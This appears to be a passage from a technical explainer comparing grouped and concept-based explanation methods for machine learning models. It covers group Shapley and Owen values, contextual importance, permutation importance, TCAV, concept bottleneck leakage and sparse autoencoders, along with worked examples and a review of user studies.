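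The Shapley value divides each term equally among its members, as *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) explains. If the groups are the players, it instead divides each term equally among the groups that have a feature in that term. The next table compares a group's share of a term in the two cases.

| Features in the term | Sum of members' values | Group as one player |
|---|---|---|
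| One, in the group | 1 | 1 |
| Two, both in the group | 1 | 1 |
| Two, one of them in the group | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Three, two in the group and one outside | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Three, one in the group and two in another group | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Three, each in a different group | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Terms with one or two features never cause a disagreement. A larger term causes one only if it spans several groups and those groups contribute unequal numbers of features to it. The Owen value divides each term equally among the groups it spans, then equally among its features in each group.

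In *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021) derived the same result for pairs and proposed using the difference between the two scores to measure larger interactions across groups. A nonzero difference shows that such an interaction exists, but the difference can also be zero when there is one. For example, in a four-way AND with two features in each of two groups, both methods give each group 1/2, so the difference is zero.

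These terms describe the game, which can contain interactions that the model does not. Suppose three features always have the same value, with an average of 0, and the model outputs the third. The instance has the value 1 for all three. If missing features take values consistent with the known ones, as in groupShapley, knowing any one feature is enough to determine the output. The first feature in each order then gets all the credit, so each feature's Shapley value is 1/3. Features 1 and 2 together get 2/3 if we add their Shapley values, but 1/2 if we treat them as one player, even though the model is linear and uses neither.

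The simulations by Jullum and colleagues show this effect of correlation. For linear models without interactions between groups, the two scores agreed when the features were independent and diverged as the correlation increased. They also report a large difference for a model with curved two-feature interactions between groups, even when the features are independent. In that case the game has no term with more than two features, so the scores should be equal, and the difference probably comes from the computation.

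### The influence of whoever draws the groups

When each group is treated as a single player, an analyst can change one group's Shapley value by changing how the other features are grouped. Suppose a bank's model approves a loan only if the applicant passes ten tests, one of which concerns the applicant's neighbourhood. We compare an applicant who passes all ten with a baseline applicant who fails all ten. The neighbourhood test gets a value of 1/2 if the other nine tests are grouped into a single concept called "finances", but 1/10 if they are listed separately. A bank that wanted the neighbourhood to look unimportant could therefore list the tests separately.

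Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, describe the same problem in a different setting, where companies receive payment according to how much their data improve a model. They call it a "shell company attack", because a company can raise its total payment by splitting its data among subsidiaries. Splitting pays, on average, if

U(s + 3) − 3U(s + 2) + 3U(s + 1) − U(s) > 0,

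where U(s) is the expected performance of a model trained on s data points. The three-way AND meets this condition, since 1 − 0 + 0 − 0 = 1.

Splitting can also reduce a group's total. Consider a function that outputs 1 if at least two of its three features are 1, again at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of 0. If each feature is a separate player, each gets 1/3, so features 1 and 2 total 2/3. If features 1 and 2 form one player, that player produces the output alone and feature 3 adds nothing, so the group gets 1 and feature 3 gets 0. All three features play the same role in the function, but a reader of the grouped explanation would conclude that the third is irrelevant.

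Lee and colleagues require a group's score to stay the same however the others are grouped. They prove that adding up the members' Shapley values is the only rule that meets both this requirement and their versions of Shapley's conditions. Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer the sum, because it takes longer to compute and does not give the Shapley values of the game between groups.

The choice depends on whether the features in a group belong together regardless of the analyst's choices. The columns of a one-hot category do, so treating them as one player is natural. "House condition" is only one of many concepts the analyst could have chosen, and its score should not change because somebody splits "Basement" into two concepts. For vocabularies like this, summing the features' Shapley values is safer when there are few enough features to calculate them. Otherwise, the analyst can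 calculate the scores with two or three different vocabularies and check whether the main conclusions hold.

### Owen values in practice

SHAP's partition explainer calculates Owen values for a tree of groups, which a clustering algorithm usually builds from the data. Each group splits into two, and *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple formula for this case. To score a feature in one half of a group, the formula averages the feature's value with the other half absent and its value with the other half present. The calculation repeats this step at every level of the tree.

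According to SHAP's documentation, the number of model runs needed for the exact calculation with a balanced tree grows with the square of the number of features, instead of doubling with each added feature. For linear models, according to the same documentation, the results equal ordinary Shapley values.

A tree with two-way splits groups features even when the analyst doesn't want groups. With the three-way AND, the tree has to join two features first, so those two get 1/4 each and the third gets 1/2. An analyst who considers the three features equal would want 1/3 each. SHAP's newer coalition explainer allows any number of branches and lets the user name them. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* explains house prices with "HouseCharacteristics" and "Area", and divides "Area" into "Location" (latitude and longitude) and "Neighbours" (median income and population). However, the demo's code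 for these named groups calls the older partition explainer, so anyone who copies it should check which explainer it runs.

For pictures, SHAP repeatedly cuts the image in half along its longer side. Scoring every pixel separately would take too many model runs. Even if the number of runs grew only with the square of the number of pixels, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels would need about 2.5 billion. SHAP therefore limits the number of runs and always splits the region with the highest total score next. ShapBPT keeps this search but replaces the straight cuts with a tree that merges neighbouring pixels of similar colour. The regions then follow the outlines of objects more closely, so the search needs fewer splits to find the objects. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) also uses Owen values over several levels of image regions.

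### Shares of a gap and widths of a range

For the three-way AND at (1, 1, 1), changing any feature to 0 changes the output to 0, so every feature and every group has a contextual importance (CI) of 1 and a contextual utility (CU) of 1. The CIs of the three single features add up to 3 because CI measures how much each feature could change the output, rather than dividing the prediction among the features as Shapley values do.

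A group's CI therefore meets the requirement of Lee and colleagues, since it does not depend on how the analyst groups the other features. In the function that needs two inputs out of three, the pair has a CI of 1 under any vocabulary. Each single feature has a CI of 0, because the other two keep the output at 1. In this case, each feature's Shapley value of 1/3 is more informative than its CI.

Shapley values also restrict the choice of concepts. Each feature must belong to exactly one group so that the whole gap is divided exactly once. Främling's nine concepts for the Ames houses leave out some features, including the neighbourhood. In groupShapley, these would need a group of their own, so the chart would still include their contribution. CI allows omissions and overlaps, which is convenient for the analyst but makes it easier to leave out something that matters.

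CI and CU need an allowed range for each feature instead of a baseline. Widening the range can raise CI, much as choosing a different baseline changes Shapley values. An explanation should therefore state the range or baseline it uses.

### Främling's test functions

In 2022, Främling compared the methods on three functions of two features. The next table gives the scores of x₁ and x₂, in that order. It shows half the published values for contextual influence, because those are on a doubled scale.

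| Function | Instance | Output | Shapley | Contextual influence | LIME | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂ | (0.7, 0.8) | 0.77 | 0.065, 0.208 | 0.06, 0.21 | 0.040, 0.331 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂ | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.007, −0.021 | 0, 0 | −0.054, −0.097 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| Rules | (0.7, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.218, −0.046 | 0.30, 0 | 0.285, −0.117 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| Sombrero | (−7.5, −1.5) | 0.128 | 0.061, 0.032 | −0.078, 0.09 | −0.019, 0.010 | 0.724, 0.18 |

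For the linear function, contextual influence and Shapley values are the same apart from sampling error. The Shapley value of a feature in a linear model is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7 and averages of 0.5, the Shapley values at (0.7, 0.8) are 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

For the sombrero, the two methods disagree about whether x₁ raises or lowers the output, but both are correct because they compare the output with different reference levels. The Shapley values add up to 0.093, which implies a baseline of about 0.035, and the output of 0.128 is above it. Contextual influence uses the middle of the range of outputs that varying x₁ can produce. That midpoint is 0.224, which is above the output.

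Främling's main argument concerns the point (0.5, 0.5), where the exact Shapley values are both zero but CI still shows that x₂ matters more than twice as much as x₁. He writes that Shapley values fail to produce any explanation in this case. The software still draws a normal-looking chart because it scales the axis to fit the sampling errors. In Främling's 2023 test with four average features, even the signs of these errors changed from run to run.

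A defender of Shapley values can reply that zero is correct, because the values explain why a prediction differs from the average, and this one does not differ. If a student has the class average in every course, there is no gap between the student and the class for any course to explain. Zero would be wrong only if the question were which course counts most.

Shapley values can be nonzero even when the prediction is average. At (0.85, 0.35), the linear function also outputs 0.5, but its Shapley values are +0.105 and −0.105, which shows that a high x₁ makes up for a low x₂. The analyst can also choose another baseline. With a baseline of (0, 0), the values at (0.5, 0.5) are 0.15 and 0.35, in the same proportion as the weights.

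But a Shapley value of zero can mean either that a feature has an average value or that the model ignores it. CI distinguishes these cases. Anyone who wants to change a prediction needs to know which case applies, so Främling's objection is good for that purpose.

### Flowers, houses and a boy on the Titanic

In 2021, Främling and colleagues compared the three methods on trained models by two criteria. The first was that an explanation's total influence should be mostly positive for a high output and mostly negative for a low one. The second was that the explanation should match the model's observed behaviour, which they judged from graphs of the output against one feature at a time.

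For a versicolor flower from the Iris data, contextual influence and Shapley values gave nearly identical charts. LIME gave the petal width a clearly positive influence on the setosa score, although that score was 0. LIME also did worst on a Boston home predicted to be worth about $49,700. It ranked the variable for a location on the Charles River first and gave the crime rate a strong negative influence, although the graph showed that this home's crime rate was favourable.

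For the 8-year-old boy on the Titanic, they concluded that Shapley values greatly overestimate the influence of age. The test favours their own method, because CI and CU come directly from the graphs used as the standard. A graph of one feature holds the boy's other values fixed, whereas a Shapley value also counts the effect of his age in combination with other passengers' values, so the two can differ without either being wrong.

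Främling repeated the criticism in 2023 with a table of numbers that cannot be ordinary Shapley values for this prediction. They add up to 0.754, but the predicted probability is 0.636, so the baseline would have to be a negative probability.

None of these comparisons includes groups. Främling and colleagues left them out in 2021 because, they said, LIME and Shapley values have no intermediate concepts. Yet Jullum, a co-author, had proposed groupShapley in a report dated February of that year. The team could have compared CI and Shapley values for the same named groups, which would have been more relevant to the case for intermediate concepts.

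### Importance over a whole data set

The scores so far each explain one prediction. To measure how much a model relies on a feature in general, analysts often use permutation importance. They shuffle the feature's values among the instances and measure how much the model's error increases. For a group of features, they shuffle all the columns in the same way, so that each petal length stays with its petal width.

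Shuffling a group's features together matters when they can replace each other. For a classifier of objects in sky surveys, *Feature redundancy, redshift, and class-prior effects in SDSS--WISE photometric classification* (2026) reports individual importances of 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.0005 for three features that describe an object's size and form. These sum to 0.0007, but shuffling the three features together gives an importance of 0.0021, three times as much.

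The alternative is to remove the group and train a new model. Au and colleagues compared the approaches on simulated data with three groups of ten features. Group B was almost a copy of group A, and group C was independent of both.

| Group | Increase in error after shuffling | Increase in error after retraining without it | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.64 | −0.01 | 4.12 |
| B | 2.57 | 0.00 | 4.01 |
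| C | 1.75 | 1.01 | 1.54 |

The trained model relies heavily on both A and B, but a new model can do without either one because the other contains the same information. Shuffling a group shows how much the existing model relies on it, which is what somebody needs to know to understand why a bank's model rejects people. Somebody deciding which data to stop collecting needs to retrain the model without the group, to see how well a new model can do without it. Shapley shares divide the model's performance among the groups in the same way that they divide a prediction.

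Similarly, in the sky survey, redshift (how far an object's light has shifted towards red) accounts for 80.1% of the total permutation importance, but a model trained without it still scores 0.954 on a measure of accuracy, compared with 0.983 for the full model.

Retraining once per group takes a lot of compute for large models. *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (2026) reduces the compute by training many small models on random selections of groups. It then scores each group using the predictions of the small models trained without that group, so no further training is necessary.

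Explanations of single predictions can also be averaged. In 2023, Främling averaged the CIs for 500 Titanic passengers and compared them with permutation importance and average absolute Shapley values. He writes that all three measures agree on the order of the features, but in his table cabin class ranks first by CI (0.254, against 0.236 for sex), while sex ranks first by the other two.

A group's average importance depends on when one takes absolute values. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) adds the members' contributions for each instance, then averages the absolute values of the sums. If the effects of sugar and density cancel out for every wine, the pair has an importance of 0, even though each feature has a positive importance. In contrast, a group can never have a lower CI than any of its members.

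Companies use group importance to decide which features to delete. *FORTE* (Arun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that tests sets of seemingly weak features by shuffling or blanking out each whole set together, since correlated features can hide each other's importance. For a model that judges the relevance of search results, the system proposed removing 32, 48 or 59 features. All three sets passed this test, and models retrained without them performed as well as before. But removing all 59 failed Pinterest's checks in a test with live traffic, so the company deleted 48, or 43.2% of the model's features.

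## Concepts that are not sets of input features

The groups in the earlier sections are all lists of inputs, such as measurements, columns of a table or regions of a picture. No such list exists for "striped", because a zebra's stripes can appear anywhere in a photograph, and hiding the pixels that show them also hides the zebra. A network may still represent stripes internally, as a pattern across many of its neurons. Scoring a *learned concept* like this requires working with the network's internal representation.

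An analyst can search a trained network for a direction that corresponds to a concept and measure how the output changes along that direction. Or a developer can build a network that first predicts named concepts and derives the class from them.

### A direction for "striped"

Each hidden layer of a network turns a picture into a list of numbers, one per neuron, called activations. We can treat this list as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has neurons. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, represent a concept as a direction in that space. Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), works as follows:

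1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The *concept activation vector* v has length 1, is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the striped examples.
4. For each photograph x of a zebra, calculate how fast the zebra score grows as the activations move in the direction of v.

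The formula for the last step is

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v,

where a(x) is the list of activations and h is the rest of the network, which turns activations into the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.

Suppose the layer has only two neurons, v is (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient for one photograph is (2, −1). Then S(x) = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a step of 0.1 towards "striped" raises the zebra score by about 0.04. If S(x) is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8.

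Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of an image classifier, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test. "Striped" was consistently the most important of the textures that passed.

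The method can also help explain errors. Kim and colleagues applied it to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. A type of aneurysm that doctors associate with higher grades had a fairly high TCAV score for grade 1, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give these aneurysms less weight for grade 1.

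A TCAV score measures something quite different from contextual importance (CI). It counts only the sign of each slope, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every zebra photograph gets the maximum score of 1. Like other gradient-based measures, it also handles interactions poorly. An example is a smooth version of XOR, c₁ + c₂ − 2c₁c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are concepts. The output is 1 at (1, 0), where the slope for c₁ is 1, and at (0, 1), where the slope is −1. If both cases are equally common, the TCAV score of c₁ is 0.5. The significance test would discard c₁, although the output depends entirely on c₁ and c₂.

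### Testing whether a concept is necessary or sufficient

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, test separately whether a concept is *necessary* for a class, meaning the network never predicts the class without it, and whether it is *sufficient*, meaning the network always predicts the class when the concept is present. They also test whether the absence of the concept is necessary or sufficient. A single score for "lab coat" and "doctor" does not show whether the network calls everyone in a lab coat a doctor, or calls nobody a doctor without one.

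Their concept detector copies the part of the network that follows the chosen layer, starts from its weights and learns to recognise the concept. They then run the detector and the original classifier on the same unlabelled pictures and look for counterexamples. Suppose that, for 100 pictures and a cut-off of 0.5, the results are:

| | Concept detected | Concept not detected |
|---|---|---|
| Network predicts "dog" | 45 | 5 |
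| Network predicts another class | 10 | 40 |

The five dogs without the concept are counterexamples to necessity. The test combines two shares, P = 45/(45 + 5) = 0.90 and R = 40/(40 + 5) = 0.89, into

F1 = 2PR/(P + R) = 0.89.

The counterexamples to sufficiency are the ten pictures with the concept but no "dog" prediction, and F1 is 0.81. The final score is the average of F1 over all cut-offs t from 0 to 1. At each cut-off, a counterexample to necessity is a picture with a class probability above t and a concept probability below 1 − t. If the two probabilities are unrelated and evenly spread, the score is 0.5.

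Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili tried this on a network trained on photographs of cats and dogs with the correct word written on each. The caption "cat" never appeared on a photograph of a dog in training, so its absence should be both necessary and sufficient for the class "dog". In the third layer, their detector gave these relations scores of 0.78 and 0.89. With a linear detector, all four scores were nearly equal and did not reveal the designed relation. The information was present in that layer, but a flat boundary could not separate it, so a concept activation vector can miss a concept that later layers can use.

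Slopes were misleading even in the fifth layer. Moving towards the caption "cat" appeared to raise the "dog" score for every test picture, whether the detector was linear or not. Their own test found the correct relation in that layer, with a score of 0.96. Kim and colleagues had got a better result with captioned pictures of cabs and cucumbers, where TCAV scores closely followed how much each network relied on the image. The two experiments used different networks and concepts, so good results in one do not guarantee them in the other.

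Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili call these relations causal, but their test never changes the concept to see how the output responds. If every dog in the test pictures has a "dog" caption, the caption will appear necessary for the output even if the network ignores captions. The comparison with TCAV avoided this problem by using all four combinations of animal and caption. A detector can also learn to extract information that the original classifier does not use, so failing to detect a concept is stronger evidence that the classifier doesn't use it than detecting it is evidence that the classifier does.

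### Predicting the concepts first

A *concept bottleneck model* avoids the search for directions. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write its prediction as

ŷ = f(g(x)),

where g turns the input x into a short list of named concepts and f turns those concepts into the final prediction. Training requires examples with labels for both the concepts and the outcome. A developer can train g and f independently, train f on the output of a finished g, or train both jointly by minimising

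error in the outcome + λ × error in the concepts.

A larger λ keeps the concepts closer to their labels.

Koh and colleagues used ten concepts, including narrowing of the joint space and bone spurs, to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3. To see how such a model works, suppose that it has only these two concepts, each between 0 and 1, and that

grade = 2 × narrowing + 1 × spur.

If the network outputs 0.9 for narrowing and 0.8 for a spur on an X-ray, the grade is 2.6. A radiologist who recognises the spur as an artefact can set it to 0, which lowers the grade to 1.8. Because f is a function of named inputs, we can also calculate the scores described in the earlier sections. The spur has a CI of 1/3 and a contextual utility of 0.8.

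In the real model, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The jointly trained model had a typical error of 0.418 grades, and an ordinary network had 0.441. Replacing two predicted concepts with their true values reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. However, on a task with 200 bird species and 112 concepts, the jointly trained model misclassified 19.9% of photographs, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

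Koh and colleagues also tried to read the same concepts from the ordinary networks with linear detectors. For birds, the detectors were wrong about 9% of the time, compared with 3% for the bottleneck. A network that was not trained to predict a radiologist's or birdwatcher's concepts may not represent them clearly enough for a method like TCAV.

When λ was too small, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error, because the network's concept values represented something other than the concepts they were named after.

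### Information that leaks past the concepts

A predicted concept value between 0 and 1 can carry more information than the concept's name suggests. Suppose two equally common bird species both have red wings. The true concept "red wings" is 1 for both, so it cannot distinguish them. But if the network always outputs 0.9 for one species and 0.8 for the other, f can identify the species from this number alone. The explanation "because it has red wings" is then wrong, even though the network correctly predicts red wings for every bird, because f relies on the difference between 0.9 and 0.8.

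This is called *leakage*. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, measure it for each concept as

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y)),

where ĉ is the predicted concept, c the true concept and y the class. I measures how much information a concept carries about the class, and H(y) is the information needed to identify the class. In the example, the true concept carries 0 bits, the predicted concept carries 1 bit, and H(y) is 1 bit, so the leakage is 1. If the network rounds its concepts to yes or no, the leakage is 0.

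Alshami and colleagues found the same contrast in trained models. "Hard" bottlenecks, which pass on only yes or no, had almost no leakage, while "soft" ones, which pass on numbers or longer codes, consistently leaked. Preventing leakage sometimes greatly reduced accuracy. On the PartImageNet data set, which has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, a model that receives the true concepts can identify the class only about 12% of the time.

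| Model on PartImageNet | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three hard bottlenecks | 98% | 9–10% |
| Three soft bottlenecks | 98–99% | 71–75% |
| Ordinary network | – | 77% |

The soft models predict the concepts almost perfectly, but most of their class accuracy must come from information that the true concepts do not contain. A reader who sees only the named concepts would not learn what that information is.

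A low leakage score does not show that a model uses its concepts to make predictions. *Measuring What Matters (2026)* reports leakage of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, which gives each concept a list of numbers instead of one. A third design, ECBM, scored only 0.002 because it predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is desirable because real lists of concepts are rarely complete. In one experiment with only 22 bird concepts, a model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds, while a model with 500 additional unnamed values identified 73.3%. Both predicted the concepts about equally well. Training also penalised errors that the second model made when given the true concepts, which kept it responsive to corrections.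 On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for each species were the same as in the model without leakage.

This is a good argument for using such a model, but a weaker one for trusting its explanations. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanations are partial and replies that even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions when concepts are missing. However, a hard bottleneck's class prediction depends only on its named concepts, so the list of concepts includes everything f used, even though the prediction may be poor.

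Even without leakage, g may recognise a concept from the wrong evidence. In another test, Alshami and colleagues used synthetic pictures of birds with one attribute replaced by another. The models detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases, although most predicted over 95% of concepts correctly on ordinary photographs. The models had probably memorised which attributes belong to which species. Heat maps also often highlighted areas outside the relevant body part, but how often depended strongly on the method used to draw them.

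### Shapley values for learned concepts

If concepts can be incomplete, it is useful to measure how much of a model's behaviour they cover. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, train a small network to reconstruct the model's activations from the concept scores alone, and then run the rest of the model on the result. The *completeness* of a set of concepts is

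η = (accuracy from the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the model − accuracy of guessing).

ConceptSHAP uses the Shapley formula to divide the completeness score η among the concepts, instead of dividing the output for one instance. In the XOR example with random, independent inputs, using either concept alone is no better than guessing, so each has an η of 0 on its own, while the two together have an η of 1. Each concept therefore gets 1/2, whereas TCAV would have missed both.

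Yeh and colleagues applied the method to a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They found four concepts automatically, each a direction close to the activations for similar ten-word passages. To test the concepts, they added five passages typical of one concept to the end of each review.

| Concept, judged from typical passages | ConceptSHAP | Average output after adding passages (before: 0.516) |
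|---|---|---|
| Direct criticism ("worst", "awful") | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| Milder negative remarks ("not", "even") | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| Comments on the plot | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| Strong praise ("excellent", "perfect") | 0.141 | 0.678 |

All four concepts moved the output in the direction their descriptions suggest. But direct criticism lowered it far more than milder remarks did, despite having a smaller ConceptSHAP score. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the milder concept helps with weakly negative reviews that the direct criticism concept misses. ConceptSHAP measures a concept's contribution across the data set and does not predict how much adding that concept will change one review's score.

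The published scores add up to 0.901, but under the Shapley formula they should add up to the reported completeness of 0.97. At least one of these figures must therefore be approximate or come from a different calculation.

### Concepts found without labels

Many recent methods look for learned concepts without being given examples or names. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of numbers, most of them zero, and reconstructs the activations from that list. Each number corresponds to one direction in the layer's activation space. A person or a language model then names each direction by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

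The reconstruction is never quite perfect, so scores based on it describe a slightly different model. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, prove a limit on the difference:

typical error in the output ≤ L × typical error in the reconstructed activations,

where L is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the activations. If L is 5 and the typical reconstruction error is 0.1, the typical output error is at most 0.5. This is an average over many inputs, so the error for one instance can be larger. The proof also says nothing about whether the names are right.

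Other methods look for groups of neurons. *HINT* (Wang, Lee and Qi, 2022) used Shapley values to find the neurons that contribute most to recognising concepts such as "mammal" and "bird". Many neurons contributed to several concepts. Some contributed to both "bird" and "car", and the bird detector also responded to car wheels.

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, find such groups in language models without labels. They collect the activations of one layer for many words in a table A and approximate it as

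A ≈ Z × Y.

Each column of Z is a weighted group of neurons. Y has no negative entries and records how strongly each word uses each group. Most groups responded more to new sentences about their supposed concept than to neutral sentences, and they distinguished the two about as well as directions from published sparse autoencoders did.

A neuron group can respond to a concept without affecting the output, so Shafran and colleagues amplified each group while a model continued the phrase "I think that". A language model then rated how clearly the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. In two models with 2 and 8 billion parameters, the neuron groups steered the text better than sparse autoencoders in every layer tested, and often matched or beat directions calculated from labelled examples.

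The test was lenient for all the methods. It tried seven strengths, both amplified and reversed each direction, and kept the best result. In later layers, the names came from the words a direction promotes, so it is less surprising that the direction promoted those words in the test. A high score therefore shows that some setting can produce the named concept, but not that the model normally uses the direction that way.

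A more specific test used neurons for the days of the week in GPT-2 Large, an older language model. Amplifying the neurons that all seven days share raised the scores of all seven names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons that belong to only one day had these effects:

| Neurons specific to | Change for that day | Change for the other days |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
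| Wednesday | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

Each group favours the day it is named after, but the names don't show how the groups' mechanisms differ. The "Tuesday" neurons work mainly by suppressing the other days, and the "Thursday" neurons also slightly promote Wednesday.

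For images, it is less clear whether the concepts have a single meaning. Alshami and colleagues tested five bottleneck models that learn their own concepts, three of them with sparse autoencoders. The image regions that activated a concept were often dissimilar, though one type of sparse autoencoder, which learns concepts at several levels of detail, did better on average. Concepts in all five models had many meanings according to a measure based on verbal descriptions of the regions, but mostly single meanings according to a new measure based on visual similarity. Alshami and colleagues prefer the new measure because it agrees with earlier user studies, but they designed it after seeing that the old one contradicted those studies. Neither measure tests how a concept affects the model's output.

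### Compared with groups of input features

| Method | Does the name match what varies? | Does it need the model's internals? | Can other information affect the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of input features | The features are certain, but nobody checks the name | No | Yes, through features outside the group |
| Concept activation vectors | Only as well as the examples define it | Yes | Yes, through all other directions |
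| Concept bottlenecks | Labels test it, but only on familiar data | Yes, and usually a new model | Yes if soft, hardly if hard |
| Sparse autoencoders and neuron groups | Someone names it afterwards | Yes | Yes, through reconstruction errors and unnamed concepts |

A mistaken name is harder to spot for a direction across thousands of neurons than for a group of input features, where a reader can compare a name like "petal size and shape" with the two columns in the group. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", pinstripes came first, presumably because the example photographs showed people in suits. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili found that another method's detectors for sheep, cows and elephants responded most strongly to bare dirt. Analysts can catch such errors if they remember to look at the pictures with the highest scores.

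The choice of method often depends on access to the model. A customer who can only send inputs to a bank's model and read its decisions can still vary groups of features, but cannot calculate a concept activation vector. To use a concept bottleneck, the bank would have to collect concept labels and train a new model.

A form of leakage also occurs with input groups: features outside the group may carry the same information and hide its importance, as with the bleeding spots in the capsule pictures. The analyst can then add those features to the group and run the model again. This isn't possible for the unnamed information in a soft bottleneck, because there is no list of features to add.

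## What tests with people show

The case for intermediate concepts depends on people understanding them better than single features. Främling writes that developers can adapt a vocabulary to the target user, and Patil and Främling ask in their title whether these named groups of features help to explain black-box models. Both papers give worked examples but no tests on users. No published experiment appears to have compared named groups of features with single features as explanations of the same model, so the evidence has to come from experiments on related questions.

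### Bleeding in capsule pictures

Knapič and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human Decision Support System in the Medical Domain*, tested the image version of Contextual Importance and Utility (CIU) on 60 laypeople, nearly all with a background in science or technology. Each person first judged whether 16 pictures taken by a capsule camera in the digestive tract showed bleeding, then judged the same 16 with the important regions outlined by LIME, SHAP or CIU (20 people per method). Finally, they saw 12 explanations, 5 of them wrong, and judged which were correct.

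| Average per person | LIME | SHAP | CIU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions without outlines (of 16) | 13.95 | 14.05 | 14.30 |
| Correct decisions with outlines (of 16) | 14.15 | 13.40 | 14.90 |
| Explanations judged correctly (of 12) | 8.85 | 8.65 | 10.25 |
| Satisfaction (0 to 5) | 2.00 | 3.20 | 3.75 |
| Minutes for the whole study | 15.6 | 23.2 | 16.3 |

None of the explanations changed people's decisions significantly. With CIU, people got 0.6 more pictures right on average (p = 0.16, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the outlines had no effect). People were already right about 88% of the pictures without the outlines, which left little room for improvement. They always saw the outlines in the second round, so practice may account for part of the gain. But the statistical test treated the two rounds as if different people had done them, which can make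 a real improvement harder to detect.

CIU's best result was in recognising wrong explanations, where its users did better than LIME's (p = 0.018) and perhaps better than SHAP's (p = 0.073). But Knapič and colleagues tested seven hypotheses, and a standard correction for that would require p to be below about 0.007, which neither result meets. An explanation also seems to have counted as correct if it outlined the right part of the picture, so people could do well without learning anything about the network.

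CIU's users were much more satisfied than LIME's, but satisfaction did not consistently go with better decisions. The correlation between the two was positive in the SHAP group (+0.48) and negative in the LIME group (−0.52). Knapič and colleagues discuss trust but did not measure it. The outlined regions had no names, and nobody had to interpret a table of features, so the study is evidence about marking pictures, not about intermediate concepts.

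*Context-based Image Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* describes a method that divides a scene into segments, partly covers each one to measure its contextual importance, and presents the results with a sentence of text or a bar chart. In a study with 50 people, these explanations did better than existing methods based on gradients or masking. They differed from those methods in several ways, so the result does not show how much the text contributed.

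### The cost of a new name

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) asked whether the basic units of an explanation should be raw features or derived ones, such as "neurological disorder" for a collection of diseases. One argument from psychology for derived units is that people can hold only about seven items in working memory, but an item can be a familiar group. For example, the nine letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA.

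Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, ran the experiment that comes closest to testing this for named concepts. They wrote rules about which foods or medicines suit various aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Some combinations of conditions occurred in several rules. One version of the explanation defined each of these combinations once and referred to it by name in the rules. The other wrote the conditions out in full every time. Participants had to work out a recommendation, check one, or say whether a change in the alien's situation would affect it. The analysis covered 62 people for foods and 55 for medicines.

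Naming the concepts slowed people down, although Lage and colleagues had expected it to save time. People who answered correctly were about 8 seconds faster without names in one of the two domains and 13 seconds faster in the other. Each additional concept, named or not, added about 6 seconds. Accuracy did not differ significantly.

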